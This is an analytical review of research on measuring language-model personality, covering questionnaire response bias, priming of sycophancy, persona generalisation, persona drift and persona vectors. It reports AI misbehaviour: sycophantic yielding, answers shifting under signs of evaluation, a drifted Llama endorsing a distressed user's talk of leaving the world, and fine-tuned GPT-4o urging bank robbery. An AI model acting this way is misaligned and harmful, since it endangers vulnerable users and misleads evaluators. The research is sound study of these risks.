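Suppose a model's forward mean for agreeableness is 4.2 and its reverse mean is 3.8, on a scale with midpoint 3. The trait estimate is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. The model is only slightly agreeable but has a strong tendency to choose high numbers. A questionnaire with only forward items would make the model look very agreeable, with a score of 4.2, while one with only reverse items would make it look disagreeable, with a score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

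Most questionnaires are somewhere in between. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the model implies that

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

so the bias cancels only when p is one half. The 44-item Big Five Inventory has 16 reverse-keyed items, and about 27% of the bias would therefore remain in an average over the whole questionnaire. In the example, that would turn 3.2 into about 3.5. Balancing the items removes the bias from the score, but it can't supply information about the trait that the answers never contained.

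Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, not of any one model's answers. That share would be high even if every model had a strong trait, as long as they all had it to the same degree. This is a serious alternative explanation because developers train their models towards a similar helpful Assistant. But a shared, strongly agreeable character should produce agreeableness estimates well above the midpoint, and Meyer and colleagues found that the models clustered near the midpoint on every trait.

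The proprietary models, which people use most, were also significantly less biased than the open ones on agreeableness and neuroticism. On agreeableness, their bias was about the same as the median person's, though they were still more biased than humans by a stricter standard that averages over people to remove the noise in individual answers. Among the open models, bias declined only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait. There is therefore much better reason to suspect the agreeableness questionnaire in a study of small open models than in a study of Claude or GPT.

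### Why a biased questionnaire looks reliable

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its items agree with one another. To test what this agreement means in language models, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and gambling tasks, to the five personality scales. Some of the 29 measures had no reverse-keyed items, and others were balanced between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

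In the models, an instrument's apparent consistency depended almost entirely on its proportion of reverse-keyed items. That proportion had a correlation of −0.95 with the average agreement among items, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider excellent. On balanced instruments, agreement among items fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. The pattern held across ten combinations of prompting conditions, including ones that reversed the order of the answer options.

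The high alpha values in earlier studies are therefore weak evidence for a trait, because a model that always chooses 4 is perfectly consistent on a forward-only scale. Contreras found a small version of the same effect with the Big Five Inventory. Across 25 models, the forward-keyed extraversion items had an alpha of 0.93, but adding the reverse-keyed items lowered it to 0.17, so he used only the forward-keyed items. On Meyer and colleagues' account, the remaining scores are still biased, and dropping the reverse-keyed items removes the evidence of that bias.

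Behavioural tasks have the same weakness. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that tends to answer B will appear risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues found even larger biases on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaires. So a trait-based prediction can fail because the behavioural test is biased, even if the questionnaire is sound. Swapping the labels on half the trials would reveal this bias.

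The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models were biased towards high answers and others towards low ones, and a general eagerness to please, which should make models agree too much, would not explain both. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire, so it is a real property of the model, but not the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

These results are strong evidence against using human questionnaires to compare language models in their default state, but they do not show that the traits are absent. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models lack any dispositions, and note that items such as "I like to go to parties" may simply be unsuitable for them. Their study did not use persona prompts, so it also leaves part of Serapio-García and colleagues' evidence intact. A shared bias in choosing numbers could make two questionnaires agree, but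 it doesn't explain why a personality prompt would change the text that a model writes.

### A questionnaire about how language models behave

If trait-based predictions fail only because human traits don't suit language models, traits designed for the models should solve the problem. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers nobody asked for and agreeing with users' mistakes. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers and used factor analysis to find which items went together. This produced five scales with 100 items in total. The scales were very internally consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93, and the same factors appeared when he analysed the other half of the runs.

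To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave them 20 ordinary requests and collected 2,500 responses. In one request, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. In another, a user asks how many litter boxes two cats need. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on five statements (one for each scale), such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Three language models rated all 2,500.

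| Scale | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of the human ratings | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
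| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

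With only 25 models, none of the individual correlations is precise. Even the 0.40 for verbosity has an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. The average correlation is more informative, and it is low even by the modest standards of human personality research. Each model's ratings covered 7 to 19 responses, so the relevant human benchmark is the one for an average over ten occasions. That benchmark is about 0.38, well above the upper end of the interval for the average correlation.

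### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A defender of the questionnaire could attribute the low correlation to the raters, who often disagreed about individual responses. Even a good predictor will correlate weakly with a noisy measure.

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, worked out how to allow for this in 1904. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not random error. Contreras estimated it for the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed on the order of the models, with an adjustment for the smaller number of ratings in each half. If the self-reports have reliability r₁ and the ratings have reliability r₂, the observed correlation can be no higher than √(r₁r₂) on average, even if the underlying quantities are perfectly related. Dividing by this ceiling gives an estimate of what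 the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected r = observed r / √(r₁r₂)

The models' self-reports were almost identical from one set of runs to another, so nearly all of the correction comes from the ratings. For verbosity, the ceiling is about 0.56, and the observed 0.40 becomes 0.71. For guardedness, the ceiling is about 0.78, and −0.14 becomes −0.18.

The correction tests another auxiliary assumption, that the behavioural measure was good enough for the prediction to succeed. Noise in the raters' scores accounts for much of the shortfall for verbosity, but not for guardedness, where people's ratings were most reliable and the self-reports still did not match them. The ratings also agreed reasonably well with those of the language-model judges, with an average correlation of 0.51, so they reflected some real differences between the models.

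Dividing by the ceiling enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. The corrected interval for verbosity would run from about −0.3 to above 1, the highest value a correlation can take, so the estimate of 0.71 does not establish a strong relationship. The upper end for responsiveness would be about 0.67. The figures are compatible with a substantial link for some of the scales, but not for all five.

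The choice of rater also affects whether a questionnaire appears to work. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the ratings of language-model judges but only 0.18 with those of people, so a researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that the scale worked. The difference between the correlations was significant when tested alone (p = 0.04) but would not be after correcting for the five scales. If it is real, models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

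Contreras concludes that borrowed human vocabulary cannot explain the gap, and that the gap is a property of self-report in language models. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on whether the new scales avoid the bias that Meyer and colleagues found in the old ones.

### Whether the new scales could pass the forward-reverse test

To account for response bias, Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the 20 direct statements he wrote for each of the 12 kinds of behaviour he began with. But the factor analysis regrouped the statements, so the new groups were no longer balanced between regular and reverse-keyed items.

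For each of the 100 items he kept, Contreras lists whether agreement should raise or lower the score. Agreement lowers the score on every responsiveness and deference item and raises it on every guardedness, boldness and verbosity item. None of the five scales still has items in both directions, so Meyer and colleagues' test, which needs separate forward and reverse means, cannot be run on any of them. Contreras says to treat boldness and verbosity as forward-only scales, but by his scoring directions the other three are one-directional too.

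The content of the items makes this more worrying. One responsiveness item describes the model as treating user instructions as a starting point, and another describes it as following them exactly as stated. These are close to opposites, so a model with a consistent policy should agree with one and disagree with the other. Yet agreement with either lowers the responsiveness score, because the models that agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other. A response bias produces this pattern, and the boldness scale shows it too. The boldness score rises with agreement that the model adds reminders that individual situations differ, and also with agreement that it states things plainly, without qualification.

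It also suggests another reading of the deference scores, which Contreras takes to mean that every model rejects a deferential description of itself. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. Because all 26 items are reverse-scored, these low scores mean that the models agreed strongly with nearly every statement, including flattering ones, such as that they acknowledge errors directly.

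A single tendency to agree cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have produced one factor, not five. But it would make responsiveness and deference rise together, and both fall as boldness and guardedness rise. At the level of whole models, the three largest correlations between the scales fit this pattern: 0.43 between responsiveness and deference, −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and −0.64 between deference and guardedness. In the factor analysis, however, deference also correlated positively with verbosity (0.38), and a general tendency to agree would have made that correlation negative.

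The correction for unreliability accounts for random error but not for a bias that is the same in every run, which counts as perfectly reliable. Suppose that bias made up 85% of the differences between models on these scales, as it did on the human questionnaire. The scores would then correlate only √0.15, or about 0.39, with the trait they are meant to measure. If that trait had a typical human influence on behaviour, a correlation of about 0.45 once all noise is removed, the self-reports would correlate about 0.17 with true behaviour and about 0.11 with Contreras's noisy ratings, compared with the 0.09 he observed. The 85% is probably too high, because it comes from a different questionnaire and a set of models that included many more small ones. But the calculation shows that his result could arise even if the models had behavioural traits as influential as those of people.

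Scoring details have already changed one of his findings. An earlier version of the analysis averaged the items without aligning all of them first, and the resulting guardedness scores correlated −0.42 with the correct ones. He had reported a positive correlation between self-reported and observed guardedness, which disappeared once the error was fixed. The average link between self-report and observation was weak in both versions.

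A better check is possible with existing data, because Contreras released all of the responses and the 12 original groups of statements still contain both forward and reverse items. The check is to compute the forward and reverse means for each group and test whether they correlate negatively across the 25 models. If they do, the self-reports mainly reflect the content of the statements, and their failure to predict behaviour is much harder to blame on response bias.

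Until then, the results from the native questionnaire suggest that self-report is the most likely source of the failure and that the borrowed trait vocabulary probably explains little of it. The scales may be biased, the models may describe themselves inaccurately, or, as Contreras suggests, survey questions may elicit a "survey-taking" persona unlike the one that answers ordinary requests. His direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios covered the same kinds of behaviour but ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so the models' self-descriptions were not consistent across the two formats.

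The persona posit has better support than the self-reports. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so people could see that some models were more cautious than others across a range of requests. Some of this agreement may come from two people rating the same response, since their ratings could fall into different halves of the split. A more convincing test would use ratings of each model's guardedness on one set of requests to predict its ratings on a different set, without using self-reports.

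## Testing whether the conversation changed the result

A language model's reply depends on its whole input, which includes the instructions, the wording of the question, and any earlier questions and answers in the conversation. A trait-based prediction concerns a general tendency, but every test measures that tendency in one particular setting. In the simplest form,

response = T + C + e

where T is the contribution of the trait, C is the contribution of the elicitation context and e is random noise. If C differs between the questionnaire and the behavioural task, the prediction can fail while T stays the same.

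The context can also give a trait no chance to appear. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models the same personas in a survey, an essay, social media posts and two kinds of chat. GPT-4o labelled the character shown in the open-ended text. The researchers measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 if the label never changes and 1 if all the possible labels are equally common. For Llama-3.3 70B, the average was 0.07 for happy and sad characters, 0.27 for personalities and 0.40 for political positions. Much of the political inconsistency came from tasks such as short chats about jobs, music or television, where a character's politics rarely come up. The researchers counted neutral replies as inconsistent, so a character that never mentioned politics scored as badly as one that kept changing sides. Similarly, an agreeable character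 cannot give way if nobody contradicts it.

### Item order, wording and history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than 2 million questionnaire responses from 25 open models for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. Their framework, PERSIST, uses the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the items one at a time, in 250 random orders, and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. They set the temperature to 0, so nearly all the variation between runs came from the order of the items.

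Item order matters here only because earlier items in a conversation can influence the model's later answers. If every item starts a new conversation, shuffling them changes nothing.

Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Including the conversation history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in four larger ones. Rewording the items made the larger models' answers vary more than reordering alone did. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation. Rewriting the items to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference.

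A trait score can have a smaller standard deviation than the 0.3 of a single item. If the shifts in the nine agreeableness items were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the history pushed all nine answers in the same direction, the standard deviation would remain 0.3. How much such an error matters depends on the prediction. An error of 0.3 could easily reverse the order of two models that differ by 0.2, but it would hardly affect a comparison between characters two points apart.

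Tosato and colleagues measured answers to questionnaires, and answers can vary around a stable average. Their results are therefore not enough to support their suggestion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Large models answered more consistently, but that doesn't prove they have more stable personas, because their trait scores were also more extreme. As the researchers note, an answer near the end of the scale has less room to vary.

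### Signs of being tested

A model may also respond differently because its input looks like a test. According to Reusens and colleagues, a 2024 study by Salecha and others found that models shift their Big Five answers towards socially desirable ones when they infer that they are being evaluated. In PERSIST, Tosato and colleagues mention that recognising a test may influence models, but they did not measure this.

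Models may give flattering answers for reasons other than recognising a test. Reusens and colleagues found that models also had trouble playing careless and antagonistic characters outside the survey, including in tasks that look much less like a personality test. Training towards a helpful Assistant could produce this result even if the models never recognised a test. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give a model the same task with and without signs of testing and check whether the desirable behaviour weakens without them.

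Such a comparison also has to measure behaviour. A model that recognises it is being evaluated might describe itself more favourably but still give way to users just as often. Recognition would then distort the questionnaire results but not the behavioural results.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, returned to the four tasks of the earlier agreeableness study with a design that separates several of its assumptions. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied three things:

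- The instrument was either the Big Five Inventory or a questionnaire about one specific behaviour.
- The questionnaire and the task were either in the same conversation or in separate ones.
- The variation between runs came either from sampling settings and generic system prompts or from 30 persona prompts.

The behaviour-specific questionnaire came from the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior. In this theory, people's behaviour comes directly from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The items specify the behaviour and its setting. For example, a model rated its agreement with "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently" for the moral dilemmas it was about to answer. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, well above the usual figure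 for broad traits.

Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, each about a different policy. For sycophancy, one was about independent judgement and the other about deferring to the user when uncertain. Each version was run with 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, giving 54 observations per model and task. The researchers scored how closely the model's behaviour followed the policy in its questionnaire. The sycophancy task worked as in the earlier study, with 52 dilemmas.

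| Task and self-report | Same session | Separate sessions | Best Big Five trait, same session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Card game, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

These are average correlations within models. Across the first three tasks, including some weaker measures that the table omits, the same-session average was 0.40, which is within the range found in human studies. Kocielnik and colleagues left out implicit bias because they did not expect intentions to control automatic associations.

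Moving the questionnaire to a separate session made little difference to the card game, but eliminated the correlation for sycophancy. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 0.38 to 0.66, kept a clearly positive correlation across the tasks, out of 11 models. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Persona prompts did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine models, and they weakened it in the two that kept it.

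The table makes the comparison of instruments look more decisive than it is. When the researchers repeated the Big Five questionnaire with the same settings in another session, the two sets of agreeableness scores correlated only 0.07, and those for openness 0.01. This supports the earlier suspicion that small differences between runs of one model are mostly noise and can hardly predict behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues defend the Big Five scores by pointing out that items within a scale agreed well under persona prompts. But items can agree within one session without the scores repeating in the next, and even with persona prompts, agreeableness scores correlated only 0.17 between sessions.

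### How the scoring affects the correlations

Another advantage of the behaviour-specific questionnaire was that its score depended on the policy. A model that rarely changes its answers scores high for following independent judgement and low for deference. In a separate session, the task mentions neither policy, so the same behaviour produces two opposite scores. For example, a model that gives way on 80% of dilemmas would score about 0.2 for independence and 0.8 for deference.

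The published figures fit this reading. In separate sessions, the association between models' average self-reports and average behaviour is 0.00 for sycophancy, the card game and implicit bias. If the two scores mirror each other, they average 0.5 for every model, so the association has to be zero. The zeros are therefore not evidence of whether models that describe themselves as more independent are in fact more independent.

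Mirrored scores also change what a correlation within a model means. Suppose a model always expresses more support for independence than for deference. If it gives way on 80% of dilemmas, its behaviour fits the policy it supports less, and the correlation is negative. If it gives way on 20%, the correlation is positive. An average correlation near zero across models can therefore combine models that do roughly what they say with models that do the opposite.

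The same reasoning offers a simpler explanation of the implicit-bias result. The correlation would be negative if the model endorsed unbiased judgement and its word associations were equally stereotyped whatever it had endorsed. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compare the result to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. When the researchers used the raw bias scores and compared matched pairs of runs, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16.

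They also applied this paired comparison to the other tasks, to test whether a larger difference in support for the two policies goes with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card game but was −0.02 for sycophancy, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.09. The original 0.47 for sycophancy therefore reflects a jump between the two versions of the questionnaire, and the strength of a model's stated intention adds nothing detectable. The card game is better evidence that stated intentions track behaviour within a conversation.

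The honesty result seems to hold up most clearly in separate sessions, but its two policies are not opposites. One is to report calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches the chance of being right, and the other is to keep confidence stable. A model might prefer the first and also happen to score better on it, without either fact explaining the other. The result also depends heavily on three models with correlations of at least 0.86, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional.

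### Whether sycophancy is a stable trait

To find out why the sycophancy correlation disappeared, Kocielnik and colleagues compared each half of the test between the same-session and separate-session versions. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between versions. The correlation for behaviour was −0.02, and in Qwen3 235B it was −0.96. They conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behaviour, so that having it in the conversation influenced how the model then answered the dilemmas.

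This is good evidence against using same-session behaviour as a guide to other conversations, but it does not test whether a model is consistently sycophantic, because it compares behaviour after a questionnaire with behaviour without one. For example, the model that gives way on 80% of dilemmas in every fresh conversation might give way on none after the independence questionnaire and on 40% after the deference questionnaire. Its independence and deference scores would then be 1.0 and 0.4 in the same session, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 in separate sessions. The correlation would be strongly negative, even though the model's behaviour in fresh conversations is stable.

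The average rates of yielding make a more direct case for priming:

| What came before the dilemmas | Share of answers the models changed |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire about independent judgement | 0% |
| Questionnaire about deferring when uncertain | 43% |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% |
| No questionnaire | 55% |

Something about the questionnaires clearly changed the behaviour. This explains why the prediction succeeded in the same session, but not why it failed in separate sessions, where no questionnaire preceded the dilemmas. The self-reports failed there, because the models still expressed support for independent judgement but gave way more than half the time.

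There is even some evidence that models differ stably in sycophancy. In separate sessions with persona prompts, differences between models accounted for only about 16% of the variation in yielding. Yet the ranking of the models was very consistent across the 30 characters, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98, as is usual when averaging over many observations. The conditions shared the same kind of dilemma and the same form of pressure, so the ranking might not hold with others. Still, this result makes it hard to conclude from the −0.02 that no stable tendency exists.

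### Alternatives to priming

In an appendix, Kocielnik and colleagues consider three other explanations for the collapse. The first is that matching temperatures, seeds and system prompts may not be enough to recreate the same state in a new session. They reply that persona prompts made self-reports more stable without restoring the link to behaviour. For intentions, the correlation between sessions rose from 0.53 to 0.67. However, the personas included "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A TV show set designer", and these descriptions don't suggest how readily the character would defer to someone else. The reply would be stronger if the prompts had described deferential and independent characters.

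Another possible explanation is nondeterministic inference, where identical inputs can produce different outputs. The researchers argue that this would limit the correlations in every task, so it could not explain why only some collapse. That is mostly right, but the noise might not affect all tasks equally, because a close yes-or-no decision is easier to flip than a strong word association.

They also point out that people's self-reports are more stable than their specific actions. This kind of gap is therefore not unique to language models, but that does not explain what caused it here.

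Priming would predict the difference between 0% and 43% after opposite questionnaires, and these other explanations would not, so it remains the best explanation of why behaviour changed. What caused the priming is less clear. Since the Big Five questionnaire also reduced yielding without mentioning either policy, Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that any self-description makes values and traits more salient. Alternatively, a long series of questions on any topic might reduce yielding. The study did not include an unrelated questionnaire of similar length, which could have distinguished between these possibilities.

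Test recognition is a poor explanation for the difference, because the sycophancy prompt told the models in both sessions that they were participants in a behavioural study. It could still have affected the overall level. Users don't normally introduce a moral question that way, so the 55% may not apply to ordinary conversations.

### Why the correlation of 0.40 does not contradict the native questionnaire

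Contreras's average correlation of 0.09 between self-reports and human ratings compares 25 models with one another. The 0.40 compares runs of the same model in conversations where the questionnaire is still visible.

Self-reports can correlate with behaviour across each model's runs and still be useless for choosing between models. Suppose every model moves towards independence after the independence questionnaire and towards deference after the other one. Each model would show a positive correlation across its own runs, even if all the models had the same average self-report and the same average behaviour.

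Kocielnik and colleagues' estimates for differences between models are closer to what Contreras measured. In the same session, the standardised coefficients for honesty, sycophancy and the card game ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. Most were not statistically significant, and with only 11 models their confidence intervals were wide. For sycophantic intentions, the estimate was 0.16, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.57. This interval is compatible with both 0.09 and a useful relationship.

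### Whether an effect carries over to another prompt or model

A prediction can also fail because someone validated it with one prompt and then used another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* with 57 attributes, including risk tolerance, empathy and occupation. They used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a pre-trained model and its post-trained version.

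The models chose between two answers, A and B. For a question q and a persona prompt P, the researchers calculated

z(q, P) = log p(A | q, P) − log p(B | q, P)

and defined the effect of an attribute as the change in z when only that attribute changes, for example from high to low risk tolerance. If x is this effect in the pre-trained model, the simplest prediction for the post-trained model is gx, where the same multiplier g applies to every attribute. The alternative is to estimate a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and type of question. If these multipliers also improve predictions in another model or with another prompt, some of the pattern has carried over.

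In two of the seven pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, the separate multipliers predicted answers to 45 new questions significantly better than a single multiplier did. The improvement was small. In OLMo-3, the typical error fell by about 4%, from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds.

With one adjustment for overall strength, multipliers borrowed from another model predicted less accurately than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers, significantly so in 29. Adding a second adjustable parameter removed the significant losses, but no transfer had a significant benefit in the main analysis. Knowing how post-training changed the effect of a trait statement in one small model therefore did little to help predict the change in another.

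Changes to the prompt had more varied effects. When the researchers changed the wording, new multipliers predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs they tested. But when they changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern still improved predictions in four of the six. For a smaller set of psychological attributes, the old pattern also remained useful across five countries in five models. So whether a change of context can explain a failed prediction depends on what changed.

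When Zhou and colleagues placed a trait statement in a full persona profile, its effect in the pre-trained models shrank to between 2% and 10% of its effect in a short prompt. Someone who tests "You are agreeable" by itself and then adds it to a page of biography may see almost no effect, even though the model still responds to the short version. The researchers warn that such small effects are sensitive to numerical precision, and they did not establish whether the profile's content or its length caused the drop.

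They also found that similar-looking patterns can transfer badly. Multipliers from different prompts correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but mainly because effects grew or shrank together. After subtracting what all attributes had in common, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. These results come from small models choosing between two options, so the figures may differ for free-form replies or for the much larger models that most people use.

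### A procedure for testing the context

A test of the context should keep the trait claim fixed and change one feature of the conversation at a time. If the claim is that a model gives way to a user's contrary opinion on most moral dilemmas, the test should measure how often the model actually gives way, because a questionnaire score may change with the wording even when the behaviour doesn't.

Before changing anything, the researcher should repeat the test to see how much the rate varies by itself. Asking the dilemmas twice without giving an opinion would also help, because a model that answers yes or no at random would change half its answers, which could easily be mistaken for sycophancy.

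The next step is to decide how large a difference would matter. For example, the researcher might state that a feature is cleared if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in yielding lies entirely between −10 and +10 percentage points. A non-significant difference is not enough to clear it. With 52 independent dilemmas in each condition and rates near 50%, the interval extends about 19 points either side of the estimate. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 190 dilemmas per condition, and even then the feature is cleared only if the observed difference is close to zero. Using the same dilemmas in both conditions usually reduces the number needed.

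| Feature | What to compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The original dilemmas and checked paraphrases | The prediction holds only for some phrasings |
| Order and history | Dilemmas in one conversation, in several orders, and each in a new conversation | Earlier dilemmas or answers affect later ones |
| Questionnaire | No questionnaire, an unrelated one of equal length, and the trait questionnaire | If only the trait questionnaire has an effect, its content is responsible |
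| Signs of a test | An announced study and an ordinary request for advice | Test recognition may be affecting the behaviour |
| Format | A yes-or-no answer and a free reply | The forced choice creates or hides yielding |

A difference in the result explains the failed prediction only if it is in the right direction and large enough. If the prediction was that the model would yield 60% of the time and it yielded 20% of the time, a paraphrase that raises the rate to 32% has an effect, but most of the shortfall remains. If the rate reaches 60% with several new paraphrases, the original wording is a good explanation.

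Features can also work in combination, as PERSIST found with model size and history, so passing each test separately does not rule out every effect of the context. Besides influencing a character's answers, a longer history can cause persona drift, in which the model gradually stops enacting that character. In that case, the faulty assumption is about which persona was active.

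## Establishing which persona was active

A forecast based on an accurate description of one persona can fail when another persona writes the reply. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. At first the model replied cautiously that its main goal was to provide assistance. By the end, when the user talked about leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea. Someone who predicted that the model would urge the user to seek help may have understood the Assistant correctly but wrongly assumed that it was still the active persona.

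A forecast about a conversation depends on two quantities:

P(O) = Σ P(O | persona) × P(persona | conversation)

The sum runs over the personas that the model might enact. A trait description supplies only P(O | persona), and people usually assume, without saying so, that the Assistant is active with probability 1. Suppose the Assistant encourages a user's isolation in 2% of replies, while another persona does so in 60% and is active in a quarter of long emotional conversations. The overall rate in those conversations is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 60%, or 16.5%. That is about eight times the forecast, even though the description of the Assistant is accurate.

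### Four ways the Assistant can be absent

A model's persona can drift without anyone asking for a different character. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users who talked to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Gemma, Qwen and Llama stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI self-awareness, whichever model played the user.

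The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that the persona depends more on the latest message than on its earlier position, though they note that users' messages also reflect the earlier conversation.

A small experiment in Beckmann and Butlin (2026), *Where is the Mind?*, suggests that the conversation history, and not only the latest message, affects which persona is active. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious. While a model writes, it consults stored results from its processing of earlier text. Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored results for the model's own past replies and left the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the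 model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. This is only one conversation with one model, but it is safer to replay the whole conversation when trying to reproduce a drifted reply, because the last message alone may bring back the Assistant.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change the persona in every later conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because it suggests that the faulty code matters for what writing it unasked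 implies about the character.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. A trait description checked on the original GPT-4o would give false predictions for this version.

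A prompt can also assign a role openly. Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the requests alone.

Finally, the output may not be in any persona's voice. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message containing only "{prompt}", the placeholder a programmer writes where a user's text will go. The model replied with the continuation of a Python script that calls Anthropic's service. Marks and colleagues think the network processed its input as part of a code file and predicted what came next. They similarly explain an older finding that models made to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually produced text resembling their pre-training data. Neither output is evidence about whether the Assistant is agreeable or cautious,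 but an automated scorer would probably rate both anyway. Testers should therefore read a sample of raw outputs before analysing the scores.

### Measuring the persona inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text or the character.

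Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from everyone else. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and asked each version of each role the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model played the role convincingly. They also collected replies to the same questions from the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the averages:

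v = mean(Assistant) − mean(roles)

One can measure how Assistant-like a new reply is by projecting its activations h onto this direction v, using the dot product ⟨h, v⟩. A high value means the reply resembles the Assistant's.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another. It was very similar to the axis, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, so the axis was not simply a product of their decision to compare the Assistant with the rest. The order of the roles along that second direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

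The axis also predicted behaviour that was not used to build it. The researchers began 2,750 conversations with a role and a harmless question, then tried each of 440 harmful requests as the second turn. The first reply's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn. First replies near the Assistant's end were rarely followed by harmful answers. But the correlation leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained, partly because the axis measures distance from the Assistant without identifying which persona has replaced it. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

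Persona vectors give a more specific reading. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in experiments on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference between the activations as the trait's direction. The main vectors were for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with others for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's personality, and adding or subtracting them, which is called steering, changed the model's behaviour.

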